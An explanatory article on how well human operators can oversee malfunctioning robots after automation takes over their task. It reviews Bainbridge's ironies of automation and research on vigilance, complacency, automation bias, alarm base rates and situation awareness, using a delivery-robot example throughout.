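# Human oversight of malfunctioning robots by people who no longer do the robot's task

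## The job left to people when a robot does the work

Human oversight of robots means watching machines do by themselves what people used to do by hand, and stepping in when the machines fail. People have done this work in process plants and aircraft cockpits for decades, and more recently in warehouses, operating theatres and cars. The person overseeing the machine, called the operator, no longer steers the vehicle or moves the goods. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked whether an operator can still notice a fault, understand it and correct it in time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for doubt in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

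A delivery robot makes a simple example. Picture a knee-high box on wheels that carries groceries along the pavement from a shop to a customer's door. Software picks the route, steers, and brakes for pedestrians, and no courier walks alongside. The company still needs an operator at a screen, perhaps several miles away, whose duties might run like this:

- set the destination, and change it when the shop or the customer does;
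- look in on the cameras and the map from time to time;
- show the robot a way past roadworks, or steer it by hand;
- respond to warnings about a low battery, a jammed wheel or an open lid;
- send someone to fetch the robot when it tips over;
- notice when it is doing something wrong that has set off no warning.

The job consists of whatever tasks remained when the programmers had finished, and nobody would design it that way from scratch. Bainbridge saw the same thing in industrial plants, where designers who wanted to eliminate the operator still needed one for the tasks they could not work out how to automate. She wrote that these could be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and that designers might have given little thought to supporting the person who had to do them.

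### Supervisory control and the loop

Engineers call this work supervisory control. A machine performs the task, and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Sheridan (2016), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, traced robots back to devices for handling nuclear waste. A person controlled these continuously, and so was still doing the task through the device. Supervisory control came with machines that could manage stretches of the work alone. It had already spread beyond factories by the time Bainbridge wrote. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, reported that the US Army alone had 70 automated or computer-aided systems at the concept stage.

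A machine can do more or less of a task, and researchers call this the degree of automation. An influential model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do a lot of one and little of another. When a delivery robot films an obstacle and waits for the operator to choose a way round, the filming and movement are automated, but a person still makes the decision.

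People can also hand over decisions to a machine to varying degrees. A National Academies publication on unmanned vehicles distinguishes direct control, in which the operator works the vehicle, from management by consent, in which the system makes a decision and submits it for approval. Bainbridge's concerns apply most strongly to management by exception, a looser arrangement in which the machine acts without waiting for approval and the person intervenes only if something looks wrong.

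The "loop" in phrases such as "human in the loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a control loop is the cycle of sensing the state of a system, acting on it and sensing the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, found an early use in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described leaving the controller out of the loop while a computer directed the planes. Their working group brought together academics, carmakers and government researchers from Europe, North America and Japan, and its members discovered that even they did not agree on what the loop was. For driving, they settled on these definitions:

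- In the loop: the driver physically controls the vehicle and monitors the driving situation.
- On the loop: the driver does not control the vehicle but does monitor the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the situation, with or without physical control of the vehicle.

On this account, monitoring requires the driver to understand what is happening and anticipate how it will develop, not just to look. Psychologists call this situation awareness. The three states are regions of a continuum, since a driver can be paying partial attention, or can feel the steering through the wheel while the car does most of the steering.

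An operator who steers the delivery robot round the roadworks is in the loop, one who watches it closely on camera is on the loop, and one who is busy with something else is out of the loop. An operator who is out of the loop may be doing nothing wrong, because the company may want them only to answer requests. Merat and colleagues pointed out that some automated vehicles also take the driver out of the loop by design, although in practice the driver may have to keep monitoring to be ready for a request. They also cautioned that people often assumed, without concrete evidence, that being out of the loop on the road was harmful. Outside driving, the phrase often also describes an operator who has gradually lost track of the task or lost the ability to do it.

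### Stopping, sounding an alarm, failing silently

How much this matters depends on how the robot fails. In the mildest case, it stops and requests help. For example, when the delivery robot cannot find an acceptable path past the roadworks, it halts and a message appears on the operator's screen. It may be in somebody's way, but the situation is not getting worse, so the operator can take a minute to look around through the cameras.

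The operator has more to do when an alarm sounds. The robot's sensors have detected a fault during the task, such as a brake overheating on a downhill stretch. The operator knows that something is wrong, and perhaps which part is affected, but has to work out what the fault means and what to do about it while the robot keeps moving.

In a silent failure, the robot keeps operating incorrectly without detecting or reporting the fault. Suppose its position estimate drifts by two metres, placing it on the pavement when it is actually in the cycle lane. Every steering command would then be correct if the robot were on the pavement. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes the general risk as a system taking actions that suit its model of the world when the actual world is different, and notes that warnings about this go back more than 70 years.

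Bainbridge also noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. For example, a delivery robot with a dragging wheel could steer against the drag and keep a straight path until the wheel seizes. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She thought gradual decline in performance was a bad quality in a machine that someone has to monitor, although people of her time listed it as an advantage that humans had over machines.

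Engineers can change a fault from one kind to another. Adding a second position sensor that detects the drift turns a silent failure into an alarm, and programming the robot to stop when the alarm goes off turns it into a request for help. But alarm systems fail too, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when they did.

### Bainbridge's argument, claim by claim

Bainbridge wrote about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck, and not about robots. Nor did she number her claims. Her argument nevertheless comes apart into five, which can be true or false separately:

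1. Some faults will still need a person.
2. People who only watch are poor at noticing rare faults.
3. They do not know the current state of the task when they have to take it over.
4. Their skill at the task fades.
5. They must act quickly, in conditions harder than usual.

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that some faults will still need a person. If automation were complete, it would not matter how well anybody watched. Bainbridge expected people to remain because some parts of an operation cost more to automate than the product is worth, and because the public would not accept dangerous systems with no human in them. Somebody also has to deal with designers' mistakes. The claim that people will still be needed is the most vulnerable to technical progress, since every improvement in a robot leaves the operator fewer faults to handle. But progress does not necessarily make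 the operator's job easier, because rarer faults give the operator less practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Her argument about monitoring rests on vigilance experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. She concluded from them that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so automatic alarms with sound have to do the basic monitoring. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, she added, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

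A working operator keeps the current state of the task in mind. Bainbridge thought this knowledge consisted less of readings than of the results of predictions and decisions already made, including the operator's own plans. It takes time to build up, and she noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly and act at once has only minimal information.

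Bainbridge began her discussion of skill with studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, whereas under inexperienced ones it swung back and forth around the target. The ability to judge how much to correct, and when, deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may now perform like a beginner. The expert also has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections. People are also slow to recall knowledge they seldom use, and Bainbridge argued that they gain a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not let them do.

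Operators lose their skill and their awareness of a robot's current situation over different timescales. An operator who steered delivery robots by hand all day yesterday is in good practice but may still know nothing about the street corner where one has just stopped.

Conditions are harder during a takeover because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Bainbridge reasoned that the operator should then have more skill and a lighter workload than average, but that automation produces the reverse. She granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, but she wanted reliable automatic responses for failures that unfold within seconds.

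Bainbridge concluded that automation, paradoxically, gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process from moment to moment. Routine work kept the operator attentive, informed and in practice, and all of that stops when the machine takes the work over. Operators seem to have felt this. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual.

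### Borrowed skill, and decisions too fast to check

The paradox might not show at first. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day, supervised by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. If so, a good record in the early years of automation is weak evidence that the arrangement works, because it partly reflects what the operators learned in their old jobs. A company that turns its couriers into robot operators starts with people who know about kerbs, gates and dogs from years of deliveries. The people it hires ten years later will lack this knowledge unless somebody teaches them. The extent of the problem depends on the task, since an operator who supervises driverless cars may well still drive outside work, but few people weld car bodies outside work.

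Bainbridge identified another problem with monitoring that even an alert, well-practised operator would face. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more data and more exact criteria, so the person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator's judgement of what is acceptable may not be reliable either. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. One solution, which she offered as a further irony, is to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

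This claim seems too strong for robots. An operator cannot check the thousands of calculations behind a delivery robot's path, but can see that the path leads into a road. Some bad decisions have visible results that the operator can judge without redoing the computation. But these results appear only after the decision, so waiting for them uses up time the operator may need for the rescue.

### Later reassessments

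Reviewers have returned to the paper every few years. Strauch (2017), in an article also called *Ironies of Automation*, counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016, and judged that the issues it raised were still unresolved. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies in three fields and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Such reviews are good evidence that the difficulties recur, but much weaker evidence of how often operators fail, or by how much.

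In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and his colleague Erik Hollnagel accept Bainbridge's ironies and direct the same criticism at their own discipline. Human factors, they argue, has treated people as unreliable components and has used training, procedures, design and automation to make them more uniform. They think human variability is needed, because designers work from an imagined version of the job that never quite matches the job as people do it, and people have to adapt to make up the difference. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams working with a new patient monitor had to go through an elaborate routine of plugging, labelling, zeroing and assigning channels before each procedure to get a display on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, which they came to call the "normal" screen.

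Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that Bainbridge did not explicitly address what they call the substitution principle. This is the belief that a new device has only its intended effects, so a machine can replace a person in one part of the work and leave the rest unchanged. It holds only if the parts of the work do not interact. Parasuraman and colleagues had made much the same point, writing that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The courier who used to walk the route may also have noticed that a gate code had changed, or that yesterday's bag was still on the step. If noticing such things was never listed as a duty, it would not have been automated or passed to the operator.

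The reassessment therefore widens the claim that some faults will still need a person, arguing that people are needed for small adjustments all day as well as for breakdowns. It draws on cases and earlier literature and does not test any of the five claims. It also offers a rival explanation for why an operator might fail to step in. Hollnagel and Dekker cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, in which software that the pilots did not know existed pushed the nose down. The pilots lacked the knowledge they needed because the manufacturer had not given it to them, not because they had lost touch through years of idle watching.

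An argument about plants may not fully apply to robots. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) raised a similar doubt about office software in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, since research on people and automation has mostly dealt with tasks of sensing and moving, often in emergencies. Robots fit that research better because they sense and move. But the consequences of stopping them vary greatly, and Bainbridge thought the design should depend partly on those consequences. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A delivery robot can usually just stop, but a car in fast traffic or a surgical robot in the middle of a cut cannot do so as safely.

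The kind of failure therefore determines which of her claims is tested. When a robot stops and requests help, nobody needs to have been watching it, and there is usually time to think. Such failures test whether and how often robots still need people, and whether an operator can work out the situation without having followed it. They test skill only if the operator then has to move the robot by hand. When a moving robot raises an alarm, the operator does not have to detect the fault unaided, provided that the operator hears the alarm and believes it, but the failure tests knowledge of the current state, skill and speed all at once. A silent failure tests the claim about watching first, because operators cannot apply their knowledge, skill or speed to a fault they have not noticed.

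## Noticing that the robot has failed

Two operators might each be responsible for a delivery robot that has drifted into a cycle lane without raising an alarm. The first has done little but watch the camera picture for an hour and a half, and she does not notice that the kerb is now on the wrong side of it. The second came on shift ten minutes ago and is wide awake, but he is on the phone to a customer about a missing bag and has not looked at the camera picture yet.

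Both operators missed a silent failure, for different reasons. The first probably suffered a vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. The second may have been complacent, which in automation research means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A break might have helped the first operator but would not have helped the second, who needed either less to do or a reason to check the robot.

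Suppose a third operator does look at the camera picture. She sees the kerb on the wrong side, but a green label on the screen reads "on pavement", so she decides that the camera angle must be confusing her. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It often occurs together with complacency, since an operator who trusts the green label has less reason to open the camera picture. The third operator was not complacent, though, because she checked the picture before deciding to believe the label.

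### Two hours in front of a clock

Research on watching began in 1943, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts that the question went to Mackworth, whose experiments Bainbridge later relied on. Mackworth simulated the radar screen with a plain dial and a single pointer, in what became known as the clock test. The pointer moved one small step every second, and occasionally a double step. The watcher had to respond only to the double steps. Twelve came every half-hour, at irregular intervals of between 45 seconds and 10 minutes, so roughly one movement in 150 was a signal. The watch lasted two hours.

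People missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose slowly, to about 28% in the last half-hour.

These numbers support a weaker claim than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching. Mackworth's watchers were clearly worse after half an hour, but they still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of the second hour. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a missed fault is. A company could accept an operator who misses a quarter of the times a robot waits too long at a kerb, but not a quarter of the times it rolls into traffic.

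People may be worse at watching a robot than the clock test suggests. Mackworth gave his watchers 24 signals an hour, while a reliable robot might fail silently once in several weeks. The watchers also knew exactly what a signal looked like, whereas an operator has to recognise faults that nobody has described in advance.

Later researchers found the decrement in work closer to real supervision. Sawyer and colleagues observed it in people looking for intrusions into computer networks, Rees and colleagues in semi-automated train operation, and Small and colleagues in industrial process control. The decrement appears most consistently when people have to tell two similar sights or sounds apart, as in the clock test, and less consistently when they have to judge what numbers or symbols mean. An operator watching a delivery robot does both. Spotting a wobbling wheel resembles the clock test,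 while working out that the robot is on the wrong side of a kerb takes more thought.

### Missing more, or reporting less

A watcher who reports fewer faults over time may still be just as good at spotting them. To find out, researchers need both the hit rate, which is the share of real faults that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that the watcher wrongly reports as faults. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a watcher could get a perfect one by reporting every case as a fault.

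Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that every case gives the watcher some impression of wrongness, that faulty cases give a stronger impression on average, and that the watcher reports anything above a personal threshold. How well the watcher can tell faulty from sound is called sensitivity, written d′, and its formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The invented figures below show two different ways an operator's hit rate could fall from 84% to 69%.

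| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, if the operator has become reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, if the operator tells faults apart less well | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

The reluctant operator sees as well as before but wants more evidence before speaking up. The company could change that by making false reports less embarrassing or by reminding operators that faults happen. An operator whose sensitivity has dropped needs a rest or a clearer display, and encouraging them to speak up would mostly produce more false alarms.

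Researchers have disputed for over half a century which of these happened in the experiments. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, describes how the psychologist John Swets, who helped to develop signal detection theory, sorted the early studies. Two by Broadbent and Gregory found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive, and more than ten others also found no loss of sensitivity. But five studies using a continuous version of the clock test found that sensitivity fell, and all five were by one pair of researchers, working together or separately.

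Researchers still disagree about the evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues questioned it in 2016, using a new kind of task. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al.*, replied that the task was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity or caution, and that Thomson's team had misread earlier work. They also complained that Thomson's team had ignored research on what watchers expect and on how much individuals differ.

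Psychologists also disagree about the cause. One explanation is mental overload, in which the hard work of watching closely uses up a limited capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. Another is underload, in which the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so people start responding by routine. A third is that watchers still have the capacity but devote more of it to private thoughts as the watch goes on.

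Mackworth found that people did better with shorter spells of watching, breaks, feedback on their performance and, for a short time, amphetamines. These remedies do not show whether watchers' attention lapses because they are tired, bored or daydreaming. A break, for example, rests a tired watcher, relieves a bored one and interrupts a daydream. Brain imaging has not produced a simple answer either. Esterman and colleagues (2013) found that brain regions usually associated with being off task were more active when people's attention was steady, and that regions associated with attending were more active when it was unstable.

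The disagreement matters because the explanations suggest opposite changes to the job. If operators are overloaded, the company should simplify the display and shorten their monitoring shifts. If they are underloaded, it should give them something else to do, but the operator on the phone missed the fault because he was doing something else.

Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further than any one of these explanations, arguing that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans in theory as well as in practice. That seems right, but the claim is limited. A company doesn't need an operator's attention to be perfect if it has a second chance to catch the fault, and the argument doesn't establish how far short of perfect an operator's attention will fall in a given job.

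The psychologist Peter Hancock raised a different objection in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), arguing that the vigilance decrement is partly iatrogenic, or caused by the treatment itself. In a laboratory, an experimenter makes people watch a display they would never choose to watch, for signals that mean nothing to them, and then records that their attention drifts. A birdwatcher can sit in a hide all morning without being told to. If Hancock is right, the decrement is as much a result of badly designed tasks as of human attention, and better work could reduce it considerably.

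His objection is less reassuring for robot operators than it sounds, because their job can closely resemble the laboratory task. The company chooses the display, little happens on it, and the operator cannot leave. Even if such conditions partly cause the decrement, it could still occur wherever a company recreates them.

### Rare faults and false alarms

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also gave up on each picture sooner when tools were rare.

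Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. They slipped mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where few patients have cancer, and radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%. The effect occurred even among experts doing real clinical work, which makes it harder to blame on the artificiality of laboratory experiments.

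Robot faults can be far rarer than one in a hundred, and extrapolating to them from laboratory results is risky. To show people 100 targets at a rate of one in 10,000, a laboratory would have to show them a million pictures. It seems reasonable to expect a miss rate at least as high as Wolfe and his colleagues found, but we can't tell from their data how much higher it would be.

Bainbridge's solution was to have alarms do the basic monitoring. Alarms don't get bored, but rarity creates a problem for them too, as a calculation makes clear. Suppose that a delivery robot repeatedly checks its own position, and that something is wrong in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The alarm is very good by most standards: it catches 99% of faults and goes off falsely in only 1% of sound cases. In a million checks:

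- 100 involve a fault, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them;
- 999,900 are sound, and the alarm sounds for 9,999 of them;
- the alarm therefore sounds 10,098 times, and 99 of those alarms are real.

That is about 1 real alarm in 100. The general formula, with p for the share of checks that involve a fault, is:

share of alarms that are real = (p × hit rate) ÷ (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

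If the robot makes one check a minute for ten hours a day, the operator hears about six false alarms a day and one real alarm about every two and a half weeks. An operator who learns to dismiss the alarm without looking will be right 99 times out of 100.

Catching more faults would hardly help. An alarm that caught all 100 faults would still be real only about 1 time in 100, because almost all the alarms come from cases with no fault. The designers have to reduce false alarms. Suppose they cut the rate from 1% to 0.01% by making the same sensor harder to trigger. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, it would then catch only about 82% of the faults. Nearly half the alarms would be real, so the operator would have good reason to respond, but about 18 faults in every 100 would produce no alarm, up from 1. To reduce false alarms without missing more faults, the designers would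 need a better sensor or a second, independent one.

Some false alarms do little harm. If the operator can check each one by glancing at a camera for ten seconds, six a day take a minute in total. False alarms become a problem when each check is slow, or when they come so often that the operator stops checking them.

Management by consent, in which the machine asks before acting, has the same problem. When nearly every proposed action is fine, a person who approves without reading is nearly always right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this among people supervising AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Users approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. This position paper is about software and includes no experiment of its own, so it is only suggestive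 about robots, but it gives a reason to doubt that frequent requests would keep an operator attentive.

### Alert, but looking elsewhere

Most people who supervise machines also have other work, as did the participants in the standard experiment on complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

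The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than people with changing reliability. People seem to have checked the routine less when its performance was steady. The finding later encouraged proposals to deliberately plant faults or to give people back the manual task for short periods.

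Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a version in which watching the systems was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. This is the best evidence that complacency differs from the vigilance decrement. If participants had missed failures in the main experiment merely because they were tired or bored, removing their other tasks should not have helped, and might have made detection worse. They were able to monitor the systems, but in the main experiment their attention was on steering and fuel.

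An operator with a single robot and no other duties would not necessarily do as well. Each session lasted half an hour, about as long as it took Mackworth's watchers to start doing worse. The automated routine also failed often enough for the researchers to measure detection within a session, whereas an operator may wait weeks for a fault. The experiment used a desktop flight simulation, so it is evidence about robots only by analogy.

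Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. They argued that a missed fault does not prove that the operator was checking too little. Someone monitoring several things must look away from each of them most of the time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often. Parasuraman and colleagues had instead measured how many failures people caught.

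A calculation for the operator on the phone shows what such a standard would involve. Suppose he loses 10 seconds of other work each time he opens the camera picture. His robot fails silently once in 100 hours on average, and every minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs the company as much as 20 minutes of his work. If he looks every T minutes, the looking costs 600/T seconds an hour. A failure then lasts T/2 minutes on average before he sees it, which comes to 6T seconds for every hour of operation. The total cost is:

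600/T + 6T seconds an hour

This is lowest when T is 10, so he should look once every ten minutes. His first look is not due until ten minutes into his shift.

Even an operator who kept to this schedule would notice a fault five minutes after it began, on average. Suppose his robot drifted into the cycle lane and a cyclist hit it four minutes later. There is a 60% chance that he would not have looked during those four minutes. Looking more often would shorten the delay, but on these figures it would cost the company more in lost work than it saved. If the company thinks a collision is worse than these figures assume, it should put a higher price on the unnoticed minutes, tell the operator to look more often and give him less other work.

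The calculation also shows why it can be sensible to check a more reliable robot less often. If the robot became four times as reliable, failing once in 400 hours, the best interval between checks would double to 20 minutes. An observer who saw the operator checking half as often might call it complacency, even though the operator had adjusted correctly.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to set such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the example above, the best pattern of looking in their model was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so whether reliability matters evidently depends on how the task and its penalties are set up. They applied the model to existing results. People with constant, highly reliable automation did check inefficiently, as the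 complacency account would suggest. But their checking became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

The question matters outside the laboratory because calling an operator "complacent" also blames them. Moray and Inagaki warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes them in a discussion of whether the word is just a convenient label for impatient investigators. Investigators used it, among other terms, about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Still, some operators surely do look less than they should, and we don't need a mathematical model to see that an operator who watches a video for half an hour is one of them. But in closer cases,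 a missed fault alone isn't enough to show whether the operator was careless or overstretched.

### Checking a robot's work

Few experiments on these problems have used a real robot. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) came close with a factory task in which students inspected pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other group checked boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already inspected, with a red mark on each defect it had found. These participants had to catch unmarked defects and remove wrong marks. Panda actually only moved a webcam over trays of boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance.

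The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they spent on it, the kind of data on checking that Moray and Inagaki wanted. Everyone saw 320 pictures in four blocks, with 24 defects in each block. All the defects in the first three blocks were marked, but five in the last block were not.

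People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for people working after the robot. Yet both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each board and took about the same time. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result.

On these measures, the people working with the robot were not complacent, because they checked as much as the other group. A vigilance decrement does not explain the gap, since both groups had worked for about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept up the routine of searching while thinking less about what they saw. They compare this with Manzey and colleagues (2012), where people using an automated aid called up the information that would have revealed an error and still missed it. In a cockpit study by Sarter and colleagues (2007), most pilots looked at the display showing which automatic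 mode was active but failed to notice that it was the wrong mode for the situation. In all three cases people had the evidence in front of them, which puts the failures nearer to automation bias than to complacency. Tracking operators' eyes to make sure they were looking would not have caught the problem.

The researchers had instead expected to find social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. Two of the same group's earlier studies had suggested it might occur. Cymek and Manzey (2022) found that people who checked chemical products after someone who rarely made mistakes did so less and less often. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone, with another person or with a robot. Output did not differ between the three conditions, but people tended to report the least effort when working with the robot.

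The circuit-board result is weaker than the averages suggest. It rests on five defects and 42 students, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance if the researchers had not predicted its direction. By the last block, the people working alone had also searched for 72 defects without help, while the other group had seen every one of theirs marked in red. Less practice at finding defects, and not only less attention, may therefore explain the difference.

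The robot did not make the inspection worse overall, either. Panda supposedly found 91 of the 96 defects, or about 95%, while people working alone found about 80%. If participants left the correct marks in place, person and robot together found about 98%. But because of the lapse, people who worked with the robot overlooked an average of 1.7 of the five defects it missed, compared with about 0.8 for people who searched without marks. A company that assumed people would check as well after the robot as they did alone would expect fewer than half as many missed defects as there actually were.

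Following a robot's bad advice is the other form of automation bias. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a Georgia Tech paper by Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment that used smoke to test for it. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room first and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

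The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they found the robot lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway they had entered by. Robinette said every volunteer followed the robot's directions, however badly it had performed before. In a later count, which also covers people who stood by the robot and waited, the figure is 95%. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already gone wrong. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some still went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

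Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead people. The researchers also suggest that people under time pressure treated the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes, so the smoke and the alarm seem to have affected their trust.

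These volunteers were visitors in an unfamiliar building, not operators. They had no training in how the robot worked, no duty to supervise it and no way to stop it, and some may have guessed that researchers would not lead them into a real fire. An operator who knows the robot's usual faults would probably be more suspicious. Still, the result suggests that noticing a fault is not enough, because an experimenter told some of the volunteers that their robot had broken down and they followed it anyway.

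According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), Robinette and his colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Bainbridge made a similar demand, that automatic systems should fail obviously. Such indications would help with faults that the robot can detect, but not with silent failures.

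## Knowing what the robot was doing

Even when a robot announces a fault, the operator still needs to know what it was doing. Suppose Ruth and Colin have both steered delivery robots by hand every week for five years and would do equally well on any driving test. Ruth has been steering a robot down a sloping street for ten minutes when its brake alarm sounds. Colin is filling in forms when the same alarm sounds on an identical robot in an identical street, and the company's software passes control to him.

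Ruth and Colin now see the same camera picture, but Ruth knows that the alley on the right ends in steps, because she looked into it a minute ago and decided against it. She also knows that the left wheel slips on wet leaves and that a child on a scooter is somewhere behind the robot. Colin knows none of this, so he steers for the alley because it looks empty and he thinks a robot with bad brakes could do no harm there.

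He is as practised as she is, so lack of practice can't explain his mistake. He didn't know the current state of the task, which Bainbridge thought operators learned by doing it. He could have learned it by looking around for half a minute, but not from a refresher course. If he had also not steered a robot for years, nobody could tell from the accident whether missing knowledge or faded skill had caused it. Experiments can partly separate the two by testing people soon after they learn a task, before their skill fades.

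### Asking questions about a frozen screen

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the relevant things, such as a warning light or a kerb.
2. Comprehension: understanding what they mean together, for example that the robot is in the cycle lane.
3. Projection: anticipating what comes next, such as a cyclist reaching the robot before it can get out of the way.

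A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. For example, most of the pilots in Sarter's cockpit study perceived the mode display but did not understand that the mode was wrong.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique tests whether operators know what is going on instead of relying on their own judgement, because someone who has lost track may not realise it. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, hides the screen and asks about the situation. An operator of delivery robots might have to say which side the kerb was on, whether the robot was behind schedule, and whether it would reach the crossing before the lights changed. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

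Because the freezes are random, people can't prepare for them, but hiding the screen makes the questions partly a memory test. An operator who doesn't remember the battery level because they know where to look for it will get that question wrong without being any worse at the job. A low score is most worrying when the missing knowledge would take a long time to recover, or when the operator wouldn't think to look for it.

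### Deciding, agreeing and watching

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea with a navigation task. Students made decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices, and they had no other task to distract them. The researchers varied how much of the deciding the students did. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises the five arrangements:

- no automation: the person decides and acts;
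- decision support: the system suggests, but the person still decides;
- consensual AI: the system decides and acts, with the person's agreement;
- monitored AI: the system decides and acts, and the person can only veto;
- full automation: the system decides and acts, and the person does nothing.

Then the expert system failed and the students had to decide alone. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide. How much control the students had kept made a large difference. Both their awareness and their performance after the failure tended to be worse when the expert system had been doing more of the work.

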